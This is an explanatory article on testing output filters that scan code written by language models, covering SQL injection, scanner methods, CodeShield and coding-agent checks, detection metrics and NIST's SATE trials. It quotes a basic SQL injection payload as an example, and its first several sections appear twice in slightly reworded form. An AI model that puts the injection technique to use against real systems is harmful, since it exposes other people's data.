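# Measuring whether output filters on code-generating models catch vulnerabilities

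## What an output filter does and what counts as a catch

An output filter is an automatic check on code that a language model has written. It runs before anyone uses the code, and if it finds something suspicious, it blocks the code, warns about it or sends it back for rewriting. People use these filters because models write a lot of software, and some of it is insecure. Meta gives this reason for its own filter, *CodeShield*, on PyPI (the main public index of Python packages), and adds that even models conditioned to write secure code sometimes fail to.

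Such a filter can err by letting dangerous code through or by blocking harmless code. Measuring the filter means finding out how often it makes each error, which requires knowing which pieces of code are dangerous without relying on the filter. Establishing this ground truth takes most of the effort. The tester must also decide what the filter should catch, and one short function is enough to show how people can disagree about that.

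### A query made of joined strings

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up a customer's items by name, and the model returns this:

```python
def find_items(db, user, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
             + "' AND name = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function builds a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, by joining fixed text to the values of `user` and `name`. This works with an ordinary name, but if someone enters `x' OR 'a'='a`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. A row now matches if its owner and name are right, or if "a" equals "a". The second condition is always true, so the database returns every row in the table, including other customers' rows.

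This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard catalog entry for the flaw, works through nearly the same case. It also lists worse consequences: an attacker may be able to alter or delete records, log in as someone else, or in some setups run commands on the server. The usual repair is a parameterized query. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command:

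```python
return db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?", (user, name))
```

### Weakness and vulnerability

Whether the first version of the function is vulnerable depends on code the filter may never receive. The function is vulnerable if `name` comes from a search box on a public website. If the only caller is a nightly script that passes both values from a fixed list its programmers typed in, an attacker has no way to inject anything.

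Security specialists distinguish these cases with the terms "weakness" and "vulnerability". MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the catalog, defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product, which someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An older answer from MITRE (2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error, whatever the context, and says it sometimes has no bearing on security. The joined string is therefore a weakness wherever it occurs, but it is a vulnerability only where an attacker can use it to break the system's security policy.

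Weaknesses and vulnerabilities are cataloged separately. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list records known vulnerabilities in particular products, so many CVE records can share one CWE entry. According to the *Vulnerabilities* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the CVE program's main purpose is to identify each vulnerability uniquely and tie it to specific versions of a code base. Code that a model has just written isn't part of a released product and has no CVE record. A filter can look up the third-party libraries that the new code uses, but for the new code itself it can report at most a kind of weakness and a line number.

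Even a single kind of flaw can match more than one CWE number, because some CWE entries are broader than others. CWE-89, SQL injection, falls under CWE-943, which covers data queries of every sort, and above CWE-564, which covers SQL injection through one particular Java library. If a filter reports CWE-943 for `find_items`, it has found the right flaw under a broader name, and whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a catch.

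### Ways of checking the code

Most filters contain a scanner, a rule-based tool that looks for security weaknesses in code without running it. Vendors often call this a SAST (static application security testing) tool. Scanners differ a good deal in how much of the program they analyze.

The crudest method matches text. A pattern for the running example might be the word SELECT followed later by a quotation mark and a plus sign. Matching a pattern takes almost no time and works on incomplete programs. However, it also flags a comment that quotes the bad line as a warning, and it misses the same query when the model builds it with a different string operation. Syntax-aware rules avoid some of these errors. The tool first parses the code into calls, arguments and assignments, then matches rules against that structure. A rule might flag any call to `execute` whose argument is a string joined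 to a variable. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, works this way. Comments and layout no longer affect the result, but the rule still doesn't account for where the variable's value came from.

A data-flow analysis tool marks certain places in the code as sources, where untrusted data enters (a web form, a cookie), and others as sinks, where such data can do damage (`db.execute`). It then traces values through assignments and function calls, and raises an alert if a path leads from a source to a sink without passing a step that makes the value safe. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, works this way. This method comes much closer to showing whether an attacker can exploit the code, but it still makes errors. For SQL injection, MITRE describes two typical ones. The tool may raise a false alarm because it fails to recognize that the program validates its input properly, or it may miss a vulnerability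 because the program reaches the database through a custom function or outside library whose code the tool lacks.

The fragment from the coding assistant is awkward for data-flow analysis because it contains a sink but no source. The web form, if there is one, is in another file. Rule writers can treat every function parameter as untrusted, but then the filter flags `find_items`, which is the wrong result for the nightly script. If they require a real source instead, the filter passes `find_items`, which is the wrong result for the website. I wouldn't quite call either choice a defect.

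## What an output filter does and what counts as a catch

An output filter automatically checks code that a language model has written before anyone uses it. When the filter finds something suspicious, it blocks the code, warns about it or sends it back for rewriting. People use output filters because models write a lot of software, and some of it is insecure. Meta gives this reason for its own filter on the *CodeShield* page of PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and adds that even models conditioned to write secure code sometimes fail to.

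An output filter can err by letting dangerous code through or by blocking harmless code. To measure how often it does each, the tester needs ground truth, which is a judgment of which code is dangerous, made independently of the filter. Establishing that is most of the work. The tester also has to define what the filter should catch, and people can disagree about that even for one short function.

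### A query made of joined strings

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up a customer's items by name, and the model returns this:

```python
def find_items(db, user, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
             + "' AND name = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function builds a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, by joining fixed text to the values of `user` and `name`. This works for an ordinary name. But if someone enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name, the quotation mark after `x` ends the piece of text early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. A row now matches if its owner and name are right or if "a" equals "a", which is always true, so the database returns every row in the table, including other customers' rows.

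This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard catalog entry for the flaw, works through nearly the same case. It also lists worse consequences: an attacker may be able to alter or delete records, log in as someone else, or in some setups run commands on the server. The usual repair is a parameterized query. The program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command:

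```python
return db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?", (user, name))
```

### Weakness and vulnerability

Whether the first version of the function is vulnerable depends on code the filter may never receive. If `name` comes from a search box on a public website, the function is vulnerable. If the only caller is a nightly script that passes both values from a fixed list its programmers wrote, an attacker has no way to inject anything.

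Security specialists distinguish these cases as weaknesses and vulnerabilities. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the catalog, defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, is a specific instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product, which someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An older answer from MITRE (2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error, whatever the context, that sometimes has no bearing on security. So the joined string is a weakness wherever it occurs, but it is a vulnerability only where an attacker can use it to break the system's security policy.

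Weaknesses and vulnerabilities are cataloged separately. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list records known vulnerabilities in particular products, so many CVE records can share one CWE entry. According to the *Vulnerabilities* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the CVE program's main purpose is to identify each vulnerability uniquely and tie it to specific versions of a code base. Code that a model has just written belongs to no released product and has no CVE record, so a filter can look up only the third-party libraries that the code uses.

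CWE labels are also less definite than they look, because the entries differ in how general they are. CWE-89, SQL injection, sits below CWE-943, which covers data queries of every kind, and above CWE-564, which covers SQL injection through one Java library. A filter that reports CWE-943 for `find_items` has found the right flaw under a broader name. Whoever runs a test has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a catch.

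### Ways of checking the code

Many filters contain a scanner, a rule-based tool that looks for security weaknesses in code without running it. Vendors often call this a SAST (static application security testing) tool. Scanners differ a good deal in how much of the program they analyze.

The crudest method matches text. A pattern for the running example might be the word SELECT followed later by a quotation mark and a plus sign. Matching it takes almost no time and works on incomplete programs. But it also flags a comment that quotes the vulnerable line as a warning, and it misses the same query built with a different string operation.

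Syntax-aware rules avoid part of this problem. The tool first parses the code into calls, arguments and assignments, then matches rules against that structure. For instance, a rule might match any call to `execute` whose argument is a string joined to a variable. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, works this way. Comments and layout no longer affect the match, but a rule like this one still doesn't check where the variable's value came from.

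Data-flow analysis tools mark certain places in a program as sources, where untrusted data enters (a web form, a cookie), and others as sinks, where such data can do damage (`db.execute`). The tool then traces values through assignments and function calls, and raises an alert if a path leads from a source to a sink without passing a step that makes the value safe. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, can do this. This method comes much closer to determining whether an attacker can exploit the code, though it can't fully determine it. For SQL injection, MITRE notes that the analysis may raise a false alarm because it fails to detect that the program validates its input properly, or miss a vulnerability because the program reaches the database through a custom function or outside library whose code the tool lacks.

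The fragment from the coding assistant is hard for this method to judge because it contains a sink but no source. The web form, if there is one, is in another file, so the people who write the rules have to choose what to assume. If they treat every function parameter as untrusted, the filter flags `find_items`, which is wrong for the nightly script. If they require a real source, the filter passes `find_items`, which is wrong for the website. Neither choice is a bug, because the fragment doesn't show where the parameter's value comes from.

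Two PHP examples on MITRE's page show how small the difference between flawed and sound code can be. The flawed version reads a message number from a cookie and joins it into a query. The repaired version first converts the cookie's value to an integer, which cannot contain a quotation mark, and then joins it into the query. A rule that flags the join will therefore flag both versions, a problem that NIST's scanner trials measure with the discrimination rate. MITRE adds that the repaired program might still need an access control check, since without one a user could request somebody else's message by number. That is a separate weakness, CWE-285, which an injection rule won't find.

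The remaining method is to have a language model judge the code. Anthropic's *Claude Security* page describes a model reviewer that follows variables across files and reasons about which inputs to trust. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page, OpenAI's equivalent also tries to reproduce a suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it. Given the whole repository, a model reviewer could in principle search for the callers of `find_items` and determine whether the name comes from a website or a script. However, these descriptions come from the makers and don't include how often the reviewer is right.

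### Where the check sits and what it does

Where a filter runs determines how much code it can check and how long it can take. A filter can run as early as when the developer is typing, checking each suggestion. GitHub added one of these in 2023, a language model that imitates static analysis on unfinished code and replaces the suggestions it blocks. A filter that runs at the end of a model's response can check a complete function or file. One that runs on a pull request, where a developer proposes changes to the main code, can use the entire repository and take minutes.

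CodeShield checks code at the end of the response. Meta released it with its Llama 3 models in 2024 and later added it to a larger set of safeguards for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses this set in production. Meta's *CodeShield* documentation describes a scanner with text patterns and Semgrep rules for eight programming languages, covering more than 50 CWE entries. CodeShield does not use a model to review the code.

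The filter has two tiers to keep delays short, because a user is waiting for the answer. The first tier runs lightweight checks in under 100 milliseconds and passes code that raises no concern. Any other code goes to the second tier, where more thorough static analysis takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own production systems, about 90% of inputs need only the first tier, and the typical total delay is under 70 milliseconds. The older PyPI page puts the share of traffic that needs only the first tier at over 98%. The gap is hard to interpret because the rules and the traffic may both have changed in between.

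These figures all measure delay. The two-tier design also limits how many vulnerabilities the filter can catch, because the second tier analyzes only code that the first tier flags. The second tier can remove false alarms, but it cannot catch vulnerabilities the first tier missed. If a quick pattern check overlooks the joined string in `find_items`, the better analysis in the second tier never runs on that code.

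After a finding, the application that uses CodeShield can block the code or attach a warning. Coding agents, which carry out programming tasks over many steps, more often send the finding back to the model that wrote the code. The filter may flag vulnerable code correctly, but the model may then fail to repair it, or repair it and break something else. Testers should therefore score the flag to evaluate the filter, and examine the final code to find out whether it is safe.

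### Which coding agents scan their own output

Three of the best-known coding agents handle this quite differently as of late 2026.

| Agent | Kind of check | When it runs | What happens to a finding | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | CodeQL, search for leaked passwords and keys, library check, model review | Before the agent finishes a pull request | The agent attempts a fix | Yes |
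| Claude Code with the security guidance plugin | Text patterns, then model reviewers | After each edit, each turn and each commit | It goes back to Claude as an instruction | No |
| Codex with a security review | Model reviewer | On request, or automatically at pull requests once a team sets it up | The team gets a written review | No |

Copilot is the only one of the three that scans code by default. GitHub introduced the scan in October 2025 with *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), and it needs no extra license. Since March 2026, repository administrators can disable individual checks, for example when CodeQL takes too long on a large project, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026). In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, when they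 work inside its repositories. So a scanner may or may not check the same Codex model's code, depending on where a developer runs the model.

Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes an optional plugin and its limits. The plugin has three layers, none of which blocks anything. The first matches text against strings such as `eval(` and `pickle`. The other two are separate calls to a Claude model that starts from the changes, without the conversation that produced them. The review at the end of a turn covers at most 30 changed files and runs at most three times in a row before control returns to the user. Commits that a developer makes from their own terminal get no review, and both model layers skip without any message outside a repository managed with the version-control system Git. A test that feeds code directly to the reviewer therefore misses vulnerabilities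 that get through because the reviewer never ran.

OpenAI documents a review for Codex that users can start by hand or teams can build into their pull-request checks. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* recommends starting with advisory comments and tuning the instructions before making the review a required check, which is sensible for any filter whose false-alarm rate is unknown. OpenAI also sells a separate product, Codex Security, which is still a research preview. It scans connected GitHub repositories commit by commit and proposes patches for people to approve.

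### The four outcomes and the four rates

Once somebody has established which pieces of code are vulnerable, every item in a test falls into one of four cells.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable items that the filter flags.
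- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are vulnerable.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of sound items that the filter flags.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all items that are vulnerable.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 functions, 100 are vulnerable, so prevalence is 10%. The filter flags 60 of the vulnerable functions, for a recall of 60%, and 90 of the 900 sound ones, for a false positive rate of 10%. Only 60 of the 150 alerts are correct, so precision is 40%, even though the filter passes 90% of the sound functions.

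Recall is not enough on its own, since a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Precision depends on the filter and on prevalence, the share of functions that are vulnerable, so a precision figure means little without the prevalence. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is prevalence, precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). For a filter with r at 60% and f at 10%, precision is 86% if half the functions are vulnerable, as in a test set that pairs each flawed function with its repaired version. If 2% are vulnerable, the same filter's precision is 11%.

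An item's cell depends on whether the test counts weaknesses or vulnerabilities. If a filter flags `find_items` and the only caller is the nightly script, the alert is a true positive in a test of weaknesses but a false positive in a test of vulnerabilities. CodeShield's makers lean toward counting weaknesses. Its PyPI page describes its purpose as enforcing secure coding guidelines, and preventing insecure practices as well as directly exploitable flaws. Grading CodeShield only on exploitable code would therefore penalize it for alerts it is designed to raise, but a test of weaknesses alone would not show whether it stops attacks.

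The tester also has to decide what to count as one catch. Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial* runs the filter on a short program that stores a password using MD5, an outdated way of scrambling data. CodeShield blocks the program, which calls MD5 once, and lists three unsafe function calls, all on line 7, two under CWE-327 and one under CWE-328. That makes three alerts, one flawed line and one blocked response, so counting alerts would credit the filter with three catches for one mistake.

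### Why "issues blocked" measures none of them

Companies often report how many problems their filters have stopped. For instance, GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) says that since October 2025 its automatic checks have "prevented hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities". The announcement does not give the number of scans or how many findings proved correct when checked.

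Unless someone has confirmed each finding, a total of this kind is TP + FP, the sum of the table's top row. In the invented test it would be 150. A much better filter might also flag 150 functions, 95 of them vulnerable, for a recall of 95%, and a nearly useless one might flag 150 with only 5 vulnerable among them. The companies behind all three filters could publish the same number. Reporting the number of functions scanned as well helps only a little. If the filter flagged 150 out of 1,000, then rp + f(1 − p) equals 15%, which is one equation with three unknowns: the recall r, the false positive rate f and the share of functions that are vulnerable p.

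The total also changes for reasons unrelated to how well the filter works. It rises when more people use the product, when the model writes worse code, or when somebody adds a rule that flags too much. It falls when the model learns to write parameterized queries. If an agent rewrites its code and the filter checks it again, the same joined string can add to the count on every attempt until the agent fixes it.

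Checking the flagged items by hand would give the filter's precision. Calculating recall also requires a count of the vulnerabilities the filter missed, which an alert log doesn't contain. To get that count, somebody has to search the code that the filter passed, or start with code whose vulnerabilities they already know.

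## What NIST's trials of code scanners showed about testing them

The makers of code scanners needed to count missed vulnerabilities long before language models wrote much code. Since 2008, NIST has organized six public trials of their tools, called the Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE). NIST chooses a set of programs, the toolmakers run their tools on them and return the warnings, and researchers check the warnings against what they know about the programs. In the first trial, these researchers came from NIST and MITRE, according to Route Fifty's *NIST test puts software analysis tools through their paces* (2009). The number of entrants grew from nine in 2008 to 17 in the sixth trial, which ran from 2018 to 2023. That trial included commercial products such as Coverity and Fortify and free ones such as Clang and SpotBugs.

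NIST refuses to rank the tools. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) refers to each product by a random letter and warns readers not to use the results to rate or choose tools. This is partly because toolmakers join more readily when the exercise isn't a competition, and because NIST doesn't want to endorse products. It is also because no single number captures how well a tool performs, and a tool's score can change a great deal with the choice of test programs. Nor did the trial reproduce the way developers adapt a scanner to their own code by writing rules and suppressing false alarms.

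The teams ran their tools in 2018 and 2019, so the scores are a poor guide to scanners on sale in 2026. They are more useful as evidence about testing, because the same tools analyzed several kinds of test code, and the choice of code often affected the score at least as much as the choice of tool.

### Three kinds of test code

After five trials, NIST's researchers concluded that good test code needs three properties. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues call them relevance, statistical significance and ground truth in *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015). Relevant code resembles the software that people actually use. A statistically significant set contains enough flaws of each kind that one lucky hit hardly changes the score. Ground truth lets the tester count the flaws a tool misses. Test code with any two of these properties is easy to get, but the ideal, a collection of large production programs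 with every flaw identified, does not exist and would take immense resources to build.

The first trial used ordinary open-source programs, which are realistic and contain plenty of flaws, but nobody has a full list of those flaws. In the second trial, NIST therefore began judging a random sample of 30 warnings per tool, weighted toward the more severe ones. Judging warnings measures a tool's precision but not its recall, and the same is true of judging the alerts in an output filter's log.

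NIST later added programs with CVE records, pairing an old version that had publicly reported vulnerabilities with a newer version in which developers had fixed some or all of them. The vulnerabilities are real and their locations are known, so researchers can calculate a tool's recall and check whether it stops warning once the code is fixed. But a single program rarely has enough CVE records for a reliable percentage. If it has ten, each one accounts for ten percentage points of recall. The records don't establish precision either, since a warning elsewhere in the program could be a false alarm or an unreported vulnerability.

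Synthetic test cases are small programs written or generated to contain a particular flaw. A generator can produce thousands of them along with an answer key, so a tester can calculate every metric. But these programs are much simpler than real software.

*Evaluating Bug Finders* gives the following guide to what a tester can calculate from each:

| Metric | Production software | Software with CVE records | Synthetic cases |
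|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (which kinds of flaw the tool finds at all) | With limits | With limits | Yes |
| Recall | No | With limits | Yes |
| Precision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discrimination (whether it can tell a flaw from its repair) | No | With limits | Yes |
| Overlap (whether different tools find the same flaws) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Synthetic code does best in this table, but the table only covers whether a tester can calculate a number. NIST's results suggest that numbers from synthetic code often don't hold for real software.

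### The Juliet suite

The best-known synthetic collection is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software created. Its first version had about 60,000 test cases covering 177 CWE entries. Experts wrote short templates, each containing one weakness, and a computer combined them with different surrounding code. For example, a template for SQL injection might appear once in a plain function, once inside an `if` statement, and once with the user's input passing through a second file before reaching the query. Each case has a "bad" function with the weakness and an otherwise identical "good" function without it, so a program can grade scanners' results.

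Even this answer key contained errors. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 each corrected mistakes in the previous version, and the sixth trial revealed more in version 1.3.

In the fifth trial, which used Juliet 1.2, all eight tools that analyzed the C cases missed almost half of the 61,387 weaknesses. The four that analyzed the Java cases all missed the same 60% of 25,477 weaknesses, and only 141 (0.55%) were found by all four.

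Juliet repeats the same weakness in different surrounding code, so it also shows how much that code affects detection. In the C cases, the tools found on average about 20% of weaknesses when the surrounding code was as simple as possible. They found about 16% when it included a branch, a loop or a controlling variable, and only about 9% when the data took a complicated route, for instance through other functions or a list.

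Production software contains much more of this complexity, so we would expect tools to do worse on it. *Evaluating Bug Finders* confirms this, at least for precision. It compared the Java tools' precision on Juliet with their precision on two real programs, the chat server Openfire and the wiki software JSPWiki, and found that precision was higher on Juliet overall. The tools were also more precise on Openfire than on JSPWiki, so even a realistic program is an unreliable basis for a general figure if it is the only one tested.

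Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi (2015), working outside NIST, also used Juliet. Their paper, *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, tested three commercial tools on a selection of its cases. In C and C++, 41% of the vulnerabilities were found by all three tools and 27% by none. In Java, 21% were found by all three and 11% by none. The differences in detection between the tools were not statistically significant, and each tool's overall recall was close to or below 50%.

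Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe this recall as comparable to random guessing or worse, which is too harsh. A tool that flags code by coin toss has 50% recall but also flags half of the sound code, so a tool with the same recall and few false alarms is far better. The tools in their study also missed a smaller share of weaknesses than those in NIST's trial, where all the tools missed almost half of the C weaknesses. Different tools and a different selection of CWE entries may account for much of that gap.

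### Coverage and applicable recall

A tool can miss a flaw because it has no rule for that kind of flaw, or because it has a rule that fails in the code at hand. Recall counts both as misses. To separate them, a tester can use two further measures:

- Coverage = kinds of weakness the tool correctly reports at least once / kinds of weakness in the test.
- Applicable recall = TP / vulnerable items of the kinds the tool covers.

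Suppose a test has 10 kinds of weakness with 100 examples of each, and a tool covers four kinds and finds 240 examples. Its coverage is 40%. Its applicable recall is 60%, because it finds 240 of the 400 examples of the kinds it covers, and its ordinary recall is 24%, because it finds 240 of all 1,000. When every kind has the same number of examples, recall equals coverage multiplied by applicable recall.

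Applicable recall is useful to a toolmaker because it shows whether the existing rules work. Someone who depends on an output filter needs ordinary recall, because a language model's mistakes won't be limited to the kinds the filter covers. A vendor could accurately publish an applicable recall of 60% for the tool above, even though it misses 76% of the flaws in the test. Coverage can also make a tool look better than it is, because a kind of weakness counts as covered even if the tool correctly reports only one example out of 100.

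Because CWE entries overlap, NIST's researchers sorted them in the fifth trial into 24 broader categories that better matched what the tools report, and measured each tool's coverage within each category. The tools differed considerably in which categories they covered well. The tool with the widest coverage missed credential management flaws that two narrower tools found, so a team worried mainly about those flaws might reasonably prefer one of those two.

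### Telling a flaw from its repair

A tool can easily get high recall by flagging too much, and precision does little to expose this on paired test code. If a test contains n flawed functions and their n repaired versions, a tool that flags all of them has n true positives and n false positives. Its recall is 100%, its precision is n / 2n, or 50%, and its F1 score, a common way of combining the two into one number, is 67%. These figures look respectable even though the tool has done no analysis, and the 50% precision is just the proportion of functions in the test that are flawed.

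NIST's trials therefore use the discrimination rate, which gives credit only if the tool flags the flawed version and leaves the repaired one alone:

- Discrimination rate = flaws the tool flags in the flawed version and not in the fixed version / all flaws in the test.

A tool that flags everything has a discrimination rate of 0%, and one tool in the sixth trial came close to this. DSpace, a program for running online archives, contained 30 cross-site scripting bugs, which let an attacker's script run in another user's browser. Tool P reported all 30, and its recall of 100% would have put it first in a test that measured only recall. But it still reported 26 of the bugs after they were fixed, so its discrimination rate was 13%. Tool O found 26 of the bugs and reported none of them in the fixed version, so its recall and discrimination rate were both 87%.

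Readers need to check what a discrimination figure is a percentage of. *SATE VI Preliminary Results*, an early set of NIST slides by Loembe, uses a measure called "applicable discrimination", which is the share of the bugs a tool found that it stopped reporting in the fixed version. In Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, Tool D found 13 of 75 bugs and stopped reporting seven of them after the fix. Its applicable discrimination was therefore 54% (seven of 13), but its discrimination rate was 9% (seven of 75).

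The OWASP Benchmark, from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, deals with indiscriminate flagging differently. Version 1.2 has 2,740 small Java test cases in 11 categories, a little over half of them vulnerable and the rest made to look vulnerable. A tool's score in each category is its recall minus its false positive rate, and its overall score is the average across the categories. A tool that flags everything scores 0 (100 − 100), as does a tool that flags nothing (0 − 0) and, on average, one that flags at random. By contrast, a tool that flagged each function on a coin toss would have an average discrimination rate of 25%, because it would flag the flawed version but not the repaired one in a quarter of the pairs.

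OWASP's rule gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, which is a drawback for people choosing an output filter. A filter with 50% recall and no false alarms scores 50, and so does one with 100% recall that flags half of all sound code. Every alert from the first filter is correct, but if 2% of the code is vulnerable, only about 4% of the alerts from the second are, so users would probably turn it off. The benchmark and its answers are also public, so toolmakers can tune their tools to it.

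### Planting bugs in real programs

For the sixth trial, NIST put bugs into real programs to try to get all three properties at once: realistic surrounding code, enough bugs for statistical analysis, and a known location for each bug.

Earlier attempts at bug injection had problems. The US intelligence research agency IARPA made 7,770 test cases by inserting flawed snippets into 16 open-source programs, but the snippets were unrelated to what the programs did. LAVA, an automatic injector, can add thousands of bugs in minutes and supplies an input that triggers each one, but it alters the flow of data in somewhat unrealistic ways. EvilCoder weakens or removes a program's own security checks, which looks more like a real mistake. However, it uses static analysis to find where to make these changes, so a test built with it could favor or penalize static analysis tools.

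NIST wanted bugs that used a program's existing data, didn't change its normal behavior, and triggered only on a narrow range of inputs. It also wanted them to resemble a human programmer's work, and each to come with an exploit to prove it was real. The researchers also had to prevent bugs from interfering with one another. If one bug always triggers before the program can reach a second, a scanner may be unable to continue its analysis past the first. So after adding a bug, the team reran the exploits for earlier bugs and removed or repaired any bugs that interfered.

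The team used five sources of test code. It collected 49 reported bugs from an old version of Wireshark and added 26 of its own. DSpace had 18 existing bugs, and the team added 12. GrammaTech's automatic injector put 30 bugs into the database engine SQLite, and the team put 30 SQL injection bugs into Sakai, a system for managing online courses. The last source was a set of programs that contractors had written with deliberate vulnerabilities for the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a 2016 contest in automated defense run by the US defense research agency DARPA. NIST graded the tools on a sample of 111 of these programs.

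The ranges below leave out tools that found nothing in the program concerned:

| Program | Language | Bugs graded | Recall | Discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | C | 49 existing, 26 injected | 11–23% | 8–20% |
| SQLite | C | 30 injected | 13–87% | 10–60% |
| CGC programs | C | 111 deliberate | 1–13% | Not measured |
| DSpace | Java | 18 existing, 12 injected | 7–100% | 0–87% |
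| Sakai | Java | 30 injected | 50–67% | 40–67% |

Three of the 11 C tools found none of the bugs in any C program. NIST couldn't calculate discrimination on the CGC programs because it hadn't given participants the fixed versions. Those programs also use their own functions for handling memory and text, which may have caused problems for tools that look for the standard ones.

The same tool could score well or poorly depending on the program. Tool C had the highest discrimination rate on both Wireshark and SQLite, but its recall on the CGC programs was 5%, compared with 13% for the two best tools.

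Much of the difference between the C and Java results seems to come from the complexity of the bugs. The researchers rated how hard each bug was to find by static analysis. Bugs within one function were usually rated low, and those spanning several functions were rated medium or higher. In Wireshark, the eight tools that found anything caught between 25% and 69% of the low-complexity bugs, but at most 18% of the medium ones. One tool found one of the 12 bugs rated extreme, and the others found none. The bugs in the Java programs were all rated low or medium. They were also all injection or scripting flaws, so the trial can't separate the effect of the language from that of the kind of bug.

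This matters for output filters because people often test them on short functions, where a scanner may do much better than on a change that an agent spreads across several files.

### What the graders accepted as a find

The scores also depend on how closely a warning must match the bug. NIST's team recorded the steps that led to each bug, and analysts checked whether a tool had reported any of them. They then gave the tool one of five ratings for that bug. Three ratings counted as true positives: "match" if the tool reported the whole path to the bug, "alternate" if it found the bug by another path, and "partial" if it gave a relevant warning at one of the key steps. The other two were "hint", for a warning that might lead a reviewer to the bug indirectly, and "miss", for no relevant warning.

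In Wireshark, Tool F had 12 true positives: 11 partial matches and one full match. Its recall was 16% under NIST's rule, but would have been about 1% if only full matches had counted. Tool D had 13 true positives and 12 hints, so counting hints would have raised its recall from 17% to 33%.

A tester should choose the threshold according to what the filter does with its findings. If the filter blocks the whole response, a hint in the right place stops the vulnerable code as well as a full match does. If the filter sends its finding back to the model for repair, a vague warning may lead the model to change the wrong line.

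### Whether tools find the same bugs

NIST also measured overlap, which shows how much a second tool would add:

- Overlap of tool X over tool Y = bugs found by both X and Y / bugs found by Y.

The percentage overlap between two tools depends on which one is the baseline. In Wireshark, Tool C found 17 bugs and Tool H found 12, with eight in common, so Tool C found 67% of Tool H's bugs, while Tool H found 47% of Tool C's. Tool H found every bug that Tool G found, so adding Tool G to Tool H would have added nothing.

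Tools with low overlap in the bugs they find can work well together. On Sakai, Delaitre, Black and colleagues report that Tools O and R each found 20 of the 30 bugs and together found 29. High overlap is also useful if the tools work by different methods, because a bug that both report is more likely to be real. An output filter can flag code when either tool reports a bug, which raises recall but combines both tools' false alarms, or only when both do, which reduces false alarms but misses more bugs.

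### Planted bugs were easier to find

NIST used Wireshark to compare how well tools found existing and injected bugs in the same program. On average, the tools that found anything caught 29% of the injected bugs but only 9% of the existing ones. Their average discrimination rates were 27% for injected bugs and 6% for existing ones. No tool did better on existing bugs than on injected ones.

The injected bugs thus had a large effect on the overall score. They made up about a third of the bugs in the Wireshark test but almost two thirds of the tools' correct findings. Average recall on all 75 bugs was 16%. If the team had injected 100 similar bugs instead of 26, the same tools tested on the same real bugs would have averaged more than 22%.

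The tools also ranked differently on injected and existing bugs. Tool F found the most injected bugs, 42%, but only 2% of the existing ones. Tool C found the most existing bugs, 18%. Tool G found eight of the 26 injected bugs and none of the 49 existing ones.

Low complexity explains part of the gap. Ten of the 26 injected bugs were of low complexity, compared with six of the 49 existing ones. But injection didn't make every bug easier to find. The team created nine of the Wireshark bugs by adding a large number to a valid memory address so that it pointed far out of range. These are real bugs, but a tool that doesn't run the program has almost no way to tell such an address from a valid one. The team later concluded that these nine bugs served little purpose in the test. The tools also found none of the four injected calculation errors, although one tool found half of the eight existing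 ones. So a tester can't correct for injection by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

Of the 30 bugs automatically injected into SQLite, 26 depended on a variable that the program sets once and that an attacker can never control. Many of these were at most weaknesses by the definitions used earlier. In 14 cases, the supposed fix added a condition that could never be true, so the dangerous line could never run, and a tool could ignore that line without understanding the repair. Delaitre, Black and colleagues advise readers not to draw conclusions from the SQLite results, which include the 60% discrimination rate in the table.

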